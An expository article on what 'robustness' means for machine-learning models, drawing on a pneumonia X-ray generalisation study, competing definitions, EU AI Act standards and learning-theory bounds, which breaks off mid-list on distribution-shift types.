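# Model robustness as generalisation beyond the training data and stability of performance

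## Training, testing and the definition of model robustness

In machine learning, a model is robust when it keeps working on data unlike its training data. The difference may arise unintentionally, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone may create it deliberately to cause an error. The term is widely used in the field, but Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization* that three of the field's most influential textbooks have no index entry for it. In 2022, researchers based mainly at McMaster University in Canada wrote a definition that combines several current uses in a few sentences. To understand it, readers need to know a few terms about how people build and test models.

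### How a model learns and how its makers test it

A model that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia is a function that takes an image and returns a probability of pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built such models from 158,323 X-rays taken in three American hospital systems. Each was a neural network with almost seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the output for each input. A feature is a property of the input that a model uses to predict. In a model of house prices, a person chooses the features, such as location and size. A neural network for images forms its own features from the pixels, without anyone needing to know what they are.

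The model is trained on examples with known answers, here X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number, which is smaller the higher the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. For *n* training images *x*ᵢ with answers *y*ᵢ, the training error of a model *f* is the average loss, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ). Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce this average.

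A low training error is weak evidence that a network of that size will do well on new data, because it can fit chance features of its training examples. Developers therefore hold some data back from training. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients at each of the two larger hospital systems into a training set, 10% into a set for tuning the procedure, and 20% into a test set. They used the test set only to measure performance, which is how well the model does its task by a stated measure. They divided the data by patient so that no one's images could appear in more than one set.

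The test score estimates how well the model will perform on further data from the same source. A source's distribution is how often each kind of input and answer occurs in it, and new data from the training data's distribution are called in-distribution data. The usual assumption is that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). If the X-rays given to the model in use also come from that distribution, the test score is a fair forecast of its performance on them. Freiesleben and Grote note that practitioners mostly justify the assumption by their knowledge of the domain, since checking it statistically for data as complex as images would require vast samples.

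### The same model in another hospital

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. It is a natural shift when nobody designed the difference to cause errors. For example, when a model trained at one hospital is used at another, the second hospital has different patients and machines, and often different labelling habits.

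Zech and colleagues measured the model's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The X-rays came from three hospital systems: the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana.

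| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on one hospital's data performed clearly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither model's performance fell by a statistically significant amount at Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 images with pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

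The model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two, far above its score on either hospital separately. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites, helped by a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

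To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new data from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new data from the two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the score at Indiana fell to 0.641. The held-out test in this second case was accurate for more data from the same mixture but greatly overstated how well the model would perform at a third hospital. The study cannot determine how much of the loss between hospitals came from patients, equipment or labels, since Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted cases in which the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

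Later studies of newer networks found the same general pattern, with exceptions. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on all four. One network trained on the NIH images had an average AUC over six findings of 0.921 on NIH images, 0.652 on images from a Boston hospital and 0.516 on images from Stanford, which is hardly better than guessing. However, a different design trained on the Stanford images scored higher on Spanish images (0.880) than on Stanford images (0.816).

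Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem either. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted six foundation models, already trained on very large general or medical datasets, and two conventional networks to X-rays of adults, then tested them on children. The AUC, averaged over five labels, fell from about 92% on adults to around 78% on children, with a substantial drop for every model.

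### A definition written for a survey

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) includes robustness in a glossary written for a Delphi study, a survey that questions a panel of experts in successive rounds. The study, partly funded by Canada's Department of National Defence, was about trust in autonomous systems and the barriers to adopting them. In the first round, experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence named their top three challenges in adopting AI and their top three issues of trust. Doyle and colleagues sorted the resulting 248 concepts into 33 named groups and published short definitions of the top-ranked terms as a common reference for the later rounds.

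The panel supplied the concerns, but Doyle and colleagues drew the definitions from the literature, so the glossary is not an expert consensus on what robustness is. They warned that for many terms the literature is inconsistent and can be ambiguous, and offered their versions as a basis for further discussion.

They define model robustness as "the degree of effectiveness of a model in generalizing beyond its training data", over a range from natural shift to "tackling adversaries". They add that people also call it model stability, and that for a model to be robust "the performance deviation should be minimal".

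Each part of the definition is unclear when applied to the X-ray model. "Beyond its training data" could mean new patients at the same hospital, which any held-out test measures, or patients at another hospital. The mention of natural shift suggests the second reading but does not exclude the first. The most extreme case is an adversarial example, such as an X-ray that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. The glossary separately defines security as preventing, identifying and neutralising adversarial attacks, so security and robustness overlap. "Model stability" is not defined. The performance deviation is the difference between performance under reference conditions and under changed conditions. For the NIH model at Mount Sinai, it is 0.055 if AUC is the measure and the home test set is the reference. The definition gives no way to decide whether 0.055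 is minimal.

Much of the definition's wording can be traced to earlier sources. The opening clause follows, nearly phrase for phrase, a sentence in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) about models that generalise beyond their training data, in cases ranging from natural shift to adversaries who try to game the output. The clause about deviation resembles a March 2022 article from the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research institute with which Doyle and one co-author were affiliated. That article, *Machine Learning Robustness* (Woods, 2022), defines robustness as the degree to which performance changes between training data and new data, and adds that ideally performance "should not deviate significantly". The glossary uses "minimal" instead of "not significantly", which is stricter, at least as worded.

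Woods wrote for non-technical professionals who have to manage the risks of models, and gave them five things to watch. Doyle and colleagues repeat the five in the same order as things to which robustness is "related", without the explanations:

- Data quality is the accuracy, completeness and clarity of the data that go into the system. Wrong pneumonia labels would be a failure of it.
- Model decay is the loss of performance over time after deployment, for instance because the patients of today differ from those in the training data.
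- Feature stability concerns the properties on which the model relies. Woods advises tracking changes in them as an indicator of the model's stability.
- Precision against recall is a trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia, and recall the share of X-rays with pneumonia that the model flags.
- Input perturbations are small disturbances of the input that change the output. Under the same heading Woods puts data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data.

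This is a sensible checklist for a risk manager, but as a definition of robustness it mixes different kinds of things. Poor data are a possible cause of failure, decay is a kind of failure, and the balance of precision and recall is a choice about which errors to accept. That last item matters more than its place in the list suggests. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off of their NIH model so that recall was 95% at each hospital. At NIH, 1.5% of the X-rays it flagged showed pneumonia, compared with 40% at Mount Sinai, because pneumonia was much more common there. The model therefore had a lower AUC at Mount Sinai than at NIH but much higher precision.

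### Four citations, four senses

Doyle and colleagues cite four works for the sentence on stability and minimal deviation. Two are the works by Woods and by Cooper and colleagues, and the others come from learning theory and the philosophy of explanation. Robustness has a slightly different meaning in each of the four.

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), which the glossary cites in its later journal version, treats robustness as a property of a learning algorithm. The model the algorithm produces must have a similar loss on a training example and on a test example close to it. From this property, Xu and Mannor derive a bound on the gap between training error and expected error. Their main result assumes that all the data come from a single distribution, so it does not cover a second hospital whose data are distributed differently, or an adversary who alters the inputs.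 They also distinguish robustness from stability, so their work does not support treating the two words as synonyms. In their field, stability means that removing one example from the training set leaves the learned prediction rule nearly the same.

Woods uses the term in a managerial sense, in which a change in performance may signal an attack, a hidden bias or changed data, and the organisation should notice it and respond. Because Woods's definition compares performance with that on the training data, it combines overfitting with the effect of a new setting. In an invented example, an X-ray model has 99% accuracy on its training images, 90% on held-out images from the same hospital and 85% on images from a second hospital. The deviation is 14 points by Woods's definition, but only 5 of them are due to the change of hospital. The other 9 are ordinary overfitting, the gap between images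 the model has seen and images it has not. Zech and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing performance on two sets of held-out data.

Cooper and colleagues are concerned with who answers for the harm when a system fails. They ask whether a model "behaves as expected" under conditions that may be likely, unlikely, anomalous or adversarial, a phrase Doyle and colleagues also adopt. Cooper and colleagues value the phrase because it requires anyone who evaluates robustness to first state what they expect, so that others can hold them to it. But a model can behave as expected even when its performance changes, as when the makers of an X-ray model announce that it will lose five points in other hospitals and it does. Cooper and colleagues themselves observe that a technical claim of robustness does not settle when a deviation calls for a remedy.

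*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) discusses the robustness of explanations of predictions, such as a statement of which features mattered most. An explanation is robust when several partly independent methods arrive at it. Hancox-Li notes that robustness is sometimes called stability, which may be where the glossary's synonym comes from. In the paper's cases, however, the predictions are fairly robust but the explanations are not. A slight change to the input does not change the output, but it drastically changes the explanation a method produces. Measuring deviation in performance would not reveal this.

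It is hard to see how one definition could rest on all four works. The definition doesn't specify whether an average score, each single prediction or the explanation has to stay stable. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness should name this, along with the changes it covers and the deviation it tolerates. The definition also leaves open the reference point for measuring deviation, the measure of performance, and how small a minimal deviation is. It is unclear whether a model that is equally bad everywhere qualifies as robust. Such a model does qualify in the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), where only consistency between training and test results counts. Inácio and colleagues report both the drop and the score on children, since a small drop can accompany a poor score. It is also unclear whether a single "degree of effectiveness" can cover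 both a change of hospital and an opponent who searches for the model's mistakes.

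## What a claim of robustness has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness in machine learning has to specify what must stay stable, what may change, how far it may change and how much instability is acceptable. Without these details, nobody can test the claim "this model is robust". In everyday speech, people call a person with a strong immune system or a coffee machine that seldom breaks down "robust" without giving such details.

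### The four parts

On their definition, a target is robust to a modifier if no change in the modifier within a stated range moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as the AUC, and the modifier is the thing that changes, such as the hospital. If *T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *D* the range of changes and α the tolerance, the condition is

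*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*.

Here *d* is a distance, a rule that turns the difference between two states of the target into a number. The notation do(*M* = *m*) comes from research on causation and means setting the modifier to *m* and letting the consequences follow. The claim is true if the target would stay within the tolerance under that change, even if nobody ever makes it.

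Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the tolerance and the range of sites chosen, even when the measurements are the same. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. With a tolerance of 0.03, its AUC is robust across NIH and Indiana, but not across a range that also includes Mount Sinai. With a tolerance of 0.06, it is robust across all three.

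A claim of robustness has to specify its target, meaning what is supposed to stay stable, because a model can be robust in one respect and not in another. The NIH model's AUC fell at Mount Sinai but its precision rose, so whether it is robust to a change of hospital depends on the measure. Freiesleben and Grote also count single predictions and explanations among the possible targets.

A claim of robustness needs a modifier, which is what the target is stable against. The modifier can be almost any part of building and using a model, including how developers split their data, the training algorithm and the population in which the model is used. The only restriction is that the modifier must come before the target. For example, new patients cannot change the training error of a finished model, so the claim that its training error is robust to new patients would be true of every model.

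A claim of robustness is worthless if its range contains only the reference conditions, because every model passes, or if it contains every possible distribution, because practically none does. Freiesleben and Grote support the second point by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that there are always some distributions on which a model's performance drops. A simpler argument is that any model that gets an input wrong would have zero accuracy on a population made up entirely of copies of that input.

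Every change within the range also counts equally. Suppose a model loses 0.01 of AUC at 99 hospitals and 0.20 at one. The average loss is about 0.012, but with a tolerance of 0.05 the model is not robust over the hundred hospitals. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability and can give a reassuring estimate when a severe failure is rare. Under the stricter standard, a single unusual hospital can reverse the verdict, and the choice of range strongly affects the result. They leave that choice to the user, who should consider which changes might occur and which worst case they need a guarantee for.

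Without a stated tolerance, the reader cannot tell whether a model has passed or failed. A tolerance of zero is too strict for nearly any use, and a tolerance of 1 on the AUC excludes nothing. Freiesleben and Grote want a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers, but they offer no procedure for setting it. The tolerance also depends on the distance used to measure the change in performance, since a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% is a drop of five percentage points but a doubling of the error rate.

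The formula also has no term for sampling error. It concerns the true value of the target, which a test set can only estimate. Strictly speaking, the Indiana data contain too few pneumonia cases to establish the claim about Indiana.

### Shorter definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, which Europe has adopted. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the report calls an AI system robust if its performance stays at the same level "under any circumstances". No useful model meets this definition if it is read literally. The definition gives performance as the target but doesn't specify how to measure it. The modifier is circumstances in general, the range is all of them, and there is no tolerance, unless staying at the same level means that performance may not change at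 all.

The rest of the ISO/IEC report is more modest. Its assessment methods include statistical ones, which treat robustness as a limited drop in performance relative to an undisturbed reference set. The report also notes that a model may generalise well across distributions within one field of application and fail entirely on inputs from an unrelated one. Tamponi and colleagues point out that such standards are under copyright and not publicly available, so researchers often use other definitions.

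Software testers have one that takes the form of a subtraction. Let *E*(*S*) be the probability that a system *S* gives the right answer, and δ(*S*) the same system after a perturbation of its data, its learning program or the software library beneath it. Then

*r* = *E*(*S*) − *E*(δ(*S*)).

This definition has an explicit reference point and yields a number, and its modifiers include bugs and settings that the definitions about new data do not cover. But the formula covers one perturbation at a time and specifies no range or tolerance. It also fixes the measure as the share of right answers. Oddly, a larger *r* means a less robust system, and *r* is negative when the perturbation helps.

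Some recent definitions come closer to the four-part form. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) define robustness as the capacity to maintain reliable predictive performance under specified changes in the input, and they ask whether performance stays within "an acceptable tolerance". Their account includes all four parts, although the target is always performance and the modifier is always the input.

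### One test in two populations

Even a claim with four parts can mislead if the target is just "performance". Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease, which is its recall, and clears 80% of those who do not, which is its specificity. A specialist clinic uses it first, where half the patients have the disease. Then a public screening programme adopts it, and there the prevalence, the share of people with the disease, is 5%. The disease looks the same in both places, so recall and specificity do not change. For every 1,000 people tested, the results are these:

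| | Clinic (prevalence 50%) | Screening (prevalence 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy and flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Healthy and cleared | 400 | 760 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80.5% |
| Precision | 82% | 19% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Share of cleared people who are healthy | 89% | 99% |

With a tolerance of five points, the test is robust in accuracy and recall. It fails by a wide margin in precision, since about four out of five people it flags in the screening programme are healthy. But it has become more dependable for a doctor who uses it to rule the disease out.

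The formulas show why the measures come apart. If *p* is the prevalence, accuracy is 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which always lies between 80% and 90%. A change in prevalence alone can therefore never move this test's accuracy by more than ten points. Precision is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)), which sinks towards zero as the disease becomes rare. It stays within five points of its value in the clinic only while the prevalence is above about 42%. (Asking how large a shift must be before performance crosses a threshold is a way of measuring stability in its own right.)

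Freiesleben and Grote call this kind of change label shift, in which the distribution of the answers differs between training and use. Their example is a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020 and is then used on patients in late 2022, when a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were less typical of the disease. In that case, the symptoms of ill people change as well as the prevalence, so the model's recall could fall too and the reassuring row in the table would no longer hold.

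The right measure to target depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Tamponi and colleagues give two examples. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, because leaving out some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. A shop that uses a system to detect shoplifters may accept false alerts if the system catches nearly all the thieves, so recall matters more there. But the shop would presumably accept only so many. If a detector with the same error rates as the medical test were moved to a branch with few thieves, its recall would stay the same, but the guards would stop four honest customers for every thief.

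Recall can also be stable only because someone has held it fixed. Most models produce a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. Raising the cut-off generally increases precision and lowers recall. Zech and colleagues fixed recall at each hospital, so its stability in their data is not evidence of robustness. A claim about recall or precision should therefore specify whether the cut-off stays the same or is adjusted at each new site.

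### Gains, and models that are steadily useless

A model that answers "healthy" whatever the input never changes its predictions and never detects an ill person. Yet its accuracy rises from 50% in the clinic to 95% in the screening programme, where it exceeds the real test's accuracy by more than 14 points.

Whether that rise counts as a deviation depends on the distance function *d*. If *d* is the absolute difference, the deviation is 45 points and the model fails any tolerance below that, but if *d* counts only losses, the deviation is zero. Freiesleben and Grote use the term "distance function", and a mathematical distance is the same in both directions, so on a literal reading gains count. The statistical methods in the ISO/IEC report test only for a drop. The testers' subtraction gives an *r* of −0.45, which is better than perfect stability if a low *r* is good.

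A one-sided distance counts only losses in performance. It suits a promise to users that they will not be worse off, since they have no reason to reject a model for doing better than expected. Monitoring a model in use calls for a two-sided distance, which also counts gains, because an unexplained gain shows that the original test was a poor guide to performance elsewhere, and the cause of the gain may reverse. Gains can be sizeable: one of the networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on X-rays from Stanford had an AUC 0.064 higher on Spanish images than on Stanford's own. The constant model's gain comes entirely from the population, so the model will lose it if the disease becomes common.

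The 2023 survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* accepts that a model can be robust and useless, and calls robustness "orthogonal to performance". The constant model is an awkward case, because its predictions are stable but its accuracy varies with prevalence. A coin toss fits the survey's criterion better. It is right half the time at any prevalence, so its accuracy is consistent, even though its answer for a given patient may change from one toss to the next. The two models are thus robust with respect to different targets. The survey also maintains that robustness indicates a deeper understanding of the task, which cannot be true in general if a coin toss can be robust.

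Freiesleben and Grote take the opposite view. They hold that a model must have low error on new in-distribution data to be robust, and that if it doesn't, "robustness is the least of its problems". But their formula omits this condition, which appears only in their discussion. The constant model therefore satisfies the formula even at a tolerance of zero when the target is single predictions. They nearly concede this when they write that the concept applies generally, but that analysing a model's robustness is only meaningful once the model generalises sufficiently under ordinary conditions. They do not say how much generalisation is sufficient.

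Engineers who work on safety certification deal with this difficulty by using two definitions, both set out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021). Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Local robustness is the extent to which similar inputs receive equivalent responses. The constant model has perfect local robustness but no global robustness, because it does not perform its intended function of finding ill people.

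Stability can even be a bad sign. Freiesleben and Grote mention research on saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on. Some of these maps hardly change when researchers alter the model itself, which makes them suspect as explanations of that model.

In practice, the simplest remedy is to state a minimum level of performance along with the tolerance. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.95 where it was developed and 0.88 elsewhere, and another has 0.70 and 0.69. With a tolerance of 0.03, only the second model is robust, although the first is better in both places. A required minimum of 0.80 would exclude the second model and leave the buyer to decide whether the first model's loss of 0.07 is acceptable. The minimum may be all that matters to a hospital that can test the model on its own patients. The deviation matters more to a hospital that cannot,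 because it has to rely on a score from elsewhere. There is a separate dispute over whether robustness with such a minimum is anything more than generalisation.

### What medical researchers have meant by the word

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined how researchers in that field use the term "robustness". They searched three databases in March 2023, added records from other sources and kept 274 records that described a notion of robustness for models that support medical decisions. They excluded papers that used the word too vaguely to classify. From the rest they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, type of data, type of model and notion of robustness, and sorted the notions into eight concepts.

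Four of the concepts concern the data: input perturbations and alterations, missing data, label noise (wrong or uncertain answers in the training set), and imbalanced data, where one answer is much rarer than another. Feature extraction and selection, and model specification and learning, arise while developers build the model. External data and domain shift, and adversarial attacks, arise during validation and use. Input perturbations were the most common, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%).

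The type of robustness studied varied with the data and the model. Robustness to missing data made up 20% of the combinations that used clinical records, where gaps are routine. Label noise made up 23% of those that used images. Researchers studied adversarial attacks only in deep learning, and nearly always on images. These attacks made up 15% of the deep learning combinations. The percentages show how often researchers studied each problem, but not how often it harms patients. Balendran and colleagues doubt that adversarial attacks occur in real clinical settings, since developers and evaluators create most of them.

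In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the eight concepts are mainly a list of modifiers, so two papers on robustness to domain shift may still differ in target, range and tolerance. The feature selection concept mixes modifiers with targets. One of the review's examples is whether a model identifies the same features in different subsets of the data, which makes the features the target. Another is whether results hold under a different method of selecting features, which makes the selection method the modifier. Evidence for one of these kinds of robustness is not evidence for the other.

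Balendran and colleagues searched for variants of "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". They acknowledge that "stability", "resilience" or "reliability" might have turned up different studies. The review therefore cannot show whether medical researchers use "robustness" and "stability" as synonyms, as the glossary by Doyle and colleagues suggests.

### Robustness as a legal requirement

Leaving parts of a robustness claim unspecified has legal consequences in European Union law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main obligations on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of these systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses credit, and safety components of products, such as those used in robot-assisted surgery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity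 throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

Tamponi and colleagues object that these provisions set objectives without any parameters, measures or thresholds of acceptability. According to the Act itself, benchmarks and methods of measurement are still lacking. A company therefore knows that its system must be robust but not what it has to demonstrate. To make the requirement usable, Tamponi and colleagues separate "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the perturbations that the system should withstand. These correspond roughly to Freiesleben and Grote's target and modifier, but cover only performance and changes in the input. For Tamponi and colleagues, the relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and the tolerance should shrink as the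 risk grows.

Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images tested robustness to different kinds of change. In the first, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, researchers used six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared the AUC before and after the change. A regulator who knew only that both networks had been tested for robustness using AUC would not know that one result concerned attackers and the other a new population.

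The vagueness is justified because the same article has to cover exam scoring and surgery, and no single measure or threshold would make sense for both. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and do not want numbers in the Act. They criticise the harmonised standards, the technical documents that are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's request to the standards bodies allowed for sector-specific specifications and asked for at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them, but the plans that Tamponi and colleagues reviewed were mostly for general documents. They propose general standards for shared terms, standards for each sector beneath them, and a repository of current methods that companies can add to.

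This would reduce the guesswork, but a maker could still choose the most convenient option from the range. The maker of the test in the example above could pass by reporting accuracy and omitting precision. A sector standard would prevent this only if it fixed the measure, or at least required the maker to justify its choice by the consequences of each kind of error. The proposal would also require more documents from a process that is already late.

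The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows how late the standards are. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry of the German standards institute DIN, the plan in 2025 was for one document to cover both accuracy and robustness. Robustness now has a planned part of its own, a project that DIN dates from 4 August 2026.

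The EU postponed the obligations partly because the standards were missing. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, the requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Tamponi and colleagues find its demands too indefinite, and a company could face both problems. Who settles the details is also disputed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

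For now, companies have to choose their own tests, and the available software influences their choice. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for assessing robustness, most of them aimed at deep learning and at attacks that alter a model's inputs. Only five had any change to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. An inactive tool may still run correctly, but it will lack attacks discovered since its last update, so a model can pass its tests and fail against current methods. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the tool with the result, because the version determines which changes the model faced.

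## Generalisation beyond the training data

In the definition by Doyle and colleagues, generalising "beyond its training data" can mean generalising to new patients at the same hospital or to patients at another one. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this difference by comparing *P*, the distribution of images and answers in training, with *Q*, the distribution in use. Generalisation is ordinary when *P* = *Q* and out-of-distribution when *P* ≠ *Q*.

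If a pneumonia model is trained on X-rays from NIH, the training data alone can support a mathematical guarantee of its performance on new NIH patients. A guarantee for patients at Mount Sinai also requires assumptions about how data from the two hospitals are related. Yu and colleagues consider such assumptions unavoidable because no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

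### New cases from the same source

Xu and Mannor ask when a model's average loss on its training examples is close to its expected loss, the average over all data from the same source. For a model that reads X-rays, their idea is that the two are close if the model's loss on each training X-ray is close to its loss on similar X-rays, and if the training set contains each kind of X-ray in about the same proportion as the source.

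All possible examples are divided into *K* cells, and examples in the same cell count as similar. An example here is an X-ray together with its answer, so two images that look alike can be in different cells if only one shows pneumonia. The cells must not depend on the training data. A learning algorithm is (*K*, ε)-robust if the trained model's losses on a training example and on any other possible example in the same cell differ by at most ε.

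Suppose the *n* training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the loss lies between 0 and *M*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + *M* √((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / *n*).

The proof has three steps:

1. Swapping a training example for any other example in its cell changes the loss by at most ε. If every cell had exactly its proper share of the training data, the gap between training loss and expected loss would therefore be at most ε.
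2. The shares are never exactly right. A cell that holds 2% of the source's data may hold 1.8% or 2.3% of the training examples. An inequality for random counts shows that these errors, added up over all *K* cells, exceed the square root in the formula with probability at most δ.
3. No loss exceeds *M*, so errors in the shares can shift the average loss by at most *M* times their sum.

With 1,000 cells, 100,000 training examples, losses of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the fraction under the root is (1,386 + 6)/100,000, and the added term is about 0.12. A model with a training loss of 0.10 and an ε of 0.02 then has an expected loss of at most 0.24. With ten billion cells, the added term is about 372, which makes the bound useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

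Dividing each of ten measurements into ten intervals already produces ten billion cells, and an X-ray has thousands of pixels. Using fewer, larger cells does not solve the problem, because the examples within a cell then differ more and ε grows. Xu and Mannor's formula for neural networks shows how quickly this happens. If the absolute values of the weights feeding each unit add up to at most 2, and the units do not amplify differences, then ε for a ten-layer network is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the width of a cell. Keeping ε near 0.1 then requires cells 0.0001 wide, so even three inputs, each between 0 and 1, need a trillion cells.

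The dependence on *K* remained an open problem until Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) reduced it in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*. Their bound depends mainly on the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and only logarithmically on *K*. If 100 of the ten billion cells contain training data, the added term falls from 372 to 0.45, but with 1,000 such cells it is 1.78, which is again too large to be useful. In the real datasets that Kawaguchi and colleagues examined, the number of occupied cells was far smaller than *K*.

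The other term, ε, also has a weakness. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) points out that ε is a worst case over all cells with training data. Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model is right about a training image but wrong about one other possible image in the same cell, ε is 1 and the bound is useless, however good the model is elsewhere. The paper instead weights each cell by its share of the training data, so a cell with 1% of the data can add no more than 0.01. Two of the paper's bounds were often informative for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

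All these bounds limit the gap between training loss and expected loss, but both losses can be large. For example, a model that answers "healthy" for everyone is almost ideally robust by this definition. It has one loss for all healthy patients and another for all ill ones, so two cells are enough to describe it and ε is zero. With 100,000 examples, the added term is below 0.01.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weak form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalisation. An algorithm is weakly robust if its average loss on nearly every possible test sample of the same size as the training set exceeds its training loss by no more than a margin that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. It generalises if its expected loss exceeds its training loss by no more than such a margin. Xu and Mannor conclude from this result that robustness is "a fundamental property for learning algorithms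 to work".

This is less striking than it sounds because weak robustness drops the comparison of similar examples and instead concerns the average loss on whole samples. The average over a large fresh sample is close to the expected loss in any case. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must treat similar X-rays alike to generalise. Than and colleagues similarly note that, under the original definition, an algorithm that is not robust may produce a model that generalises well.

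### Why the guarantee does not extend to another hospital

The second step of the proof assumes that the training data and the new data have the same distribution. Without this assumption, a cell's share of the training set may differ greatly from its share of the new data. Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 on every X-ray without pneumonia and 0.60 on every X-ray with it. Two cells are again enough, and ε is zero. At NIH, where 1.2% of the images had the pneumonia label, the expected loss is 0.057. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% had it, the expected loss is 0.238, more than four times as high, even though the model's loss on each kind of X-ray is the same at both hospitals.

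Adding another term, *M* times the total difference in the cells' shares between the two hospitals, can repair the proof. In this example that term is 0.66, while the actual rise in loss is 0.18. The repaired bound is true but loose, and calculating it requires knowing how common pneumonia is at the new hospital.

Xu and Mannor extend their theorem to data in which each example depends on the one before, such as the successive positions of a robot. This extension requires the process that produces the data to settle into a single stable distribution, so it does not cover a change of hospital either.

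### Three kinds of distribution shift

How much a shift harms a model depends on which part of the distribution changes. Let *X* be the image and *Y* the answer. *P*(*X*) is how often each kind of image occurs, and *P*(*Y*) is how often each answer occurs. *P*(*Y*|*X*) is the probability of an answer given the image, and *P*(*X*|*Y*) is the probability of an image given the answer.

- In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. The new hospital has older patients or takes more pictures at the bedside, but any given image indicates pneumonia with the same probability as before.
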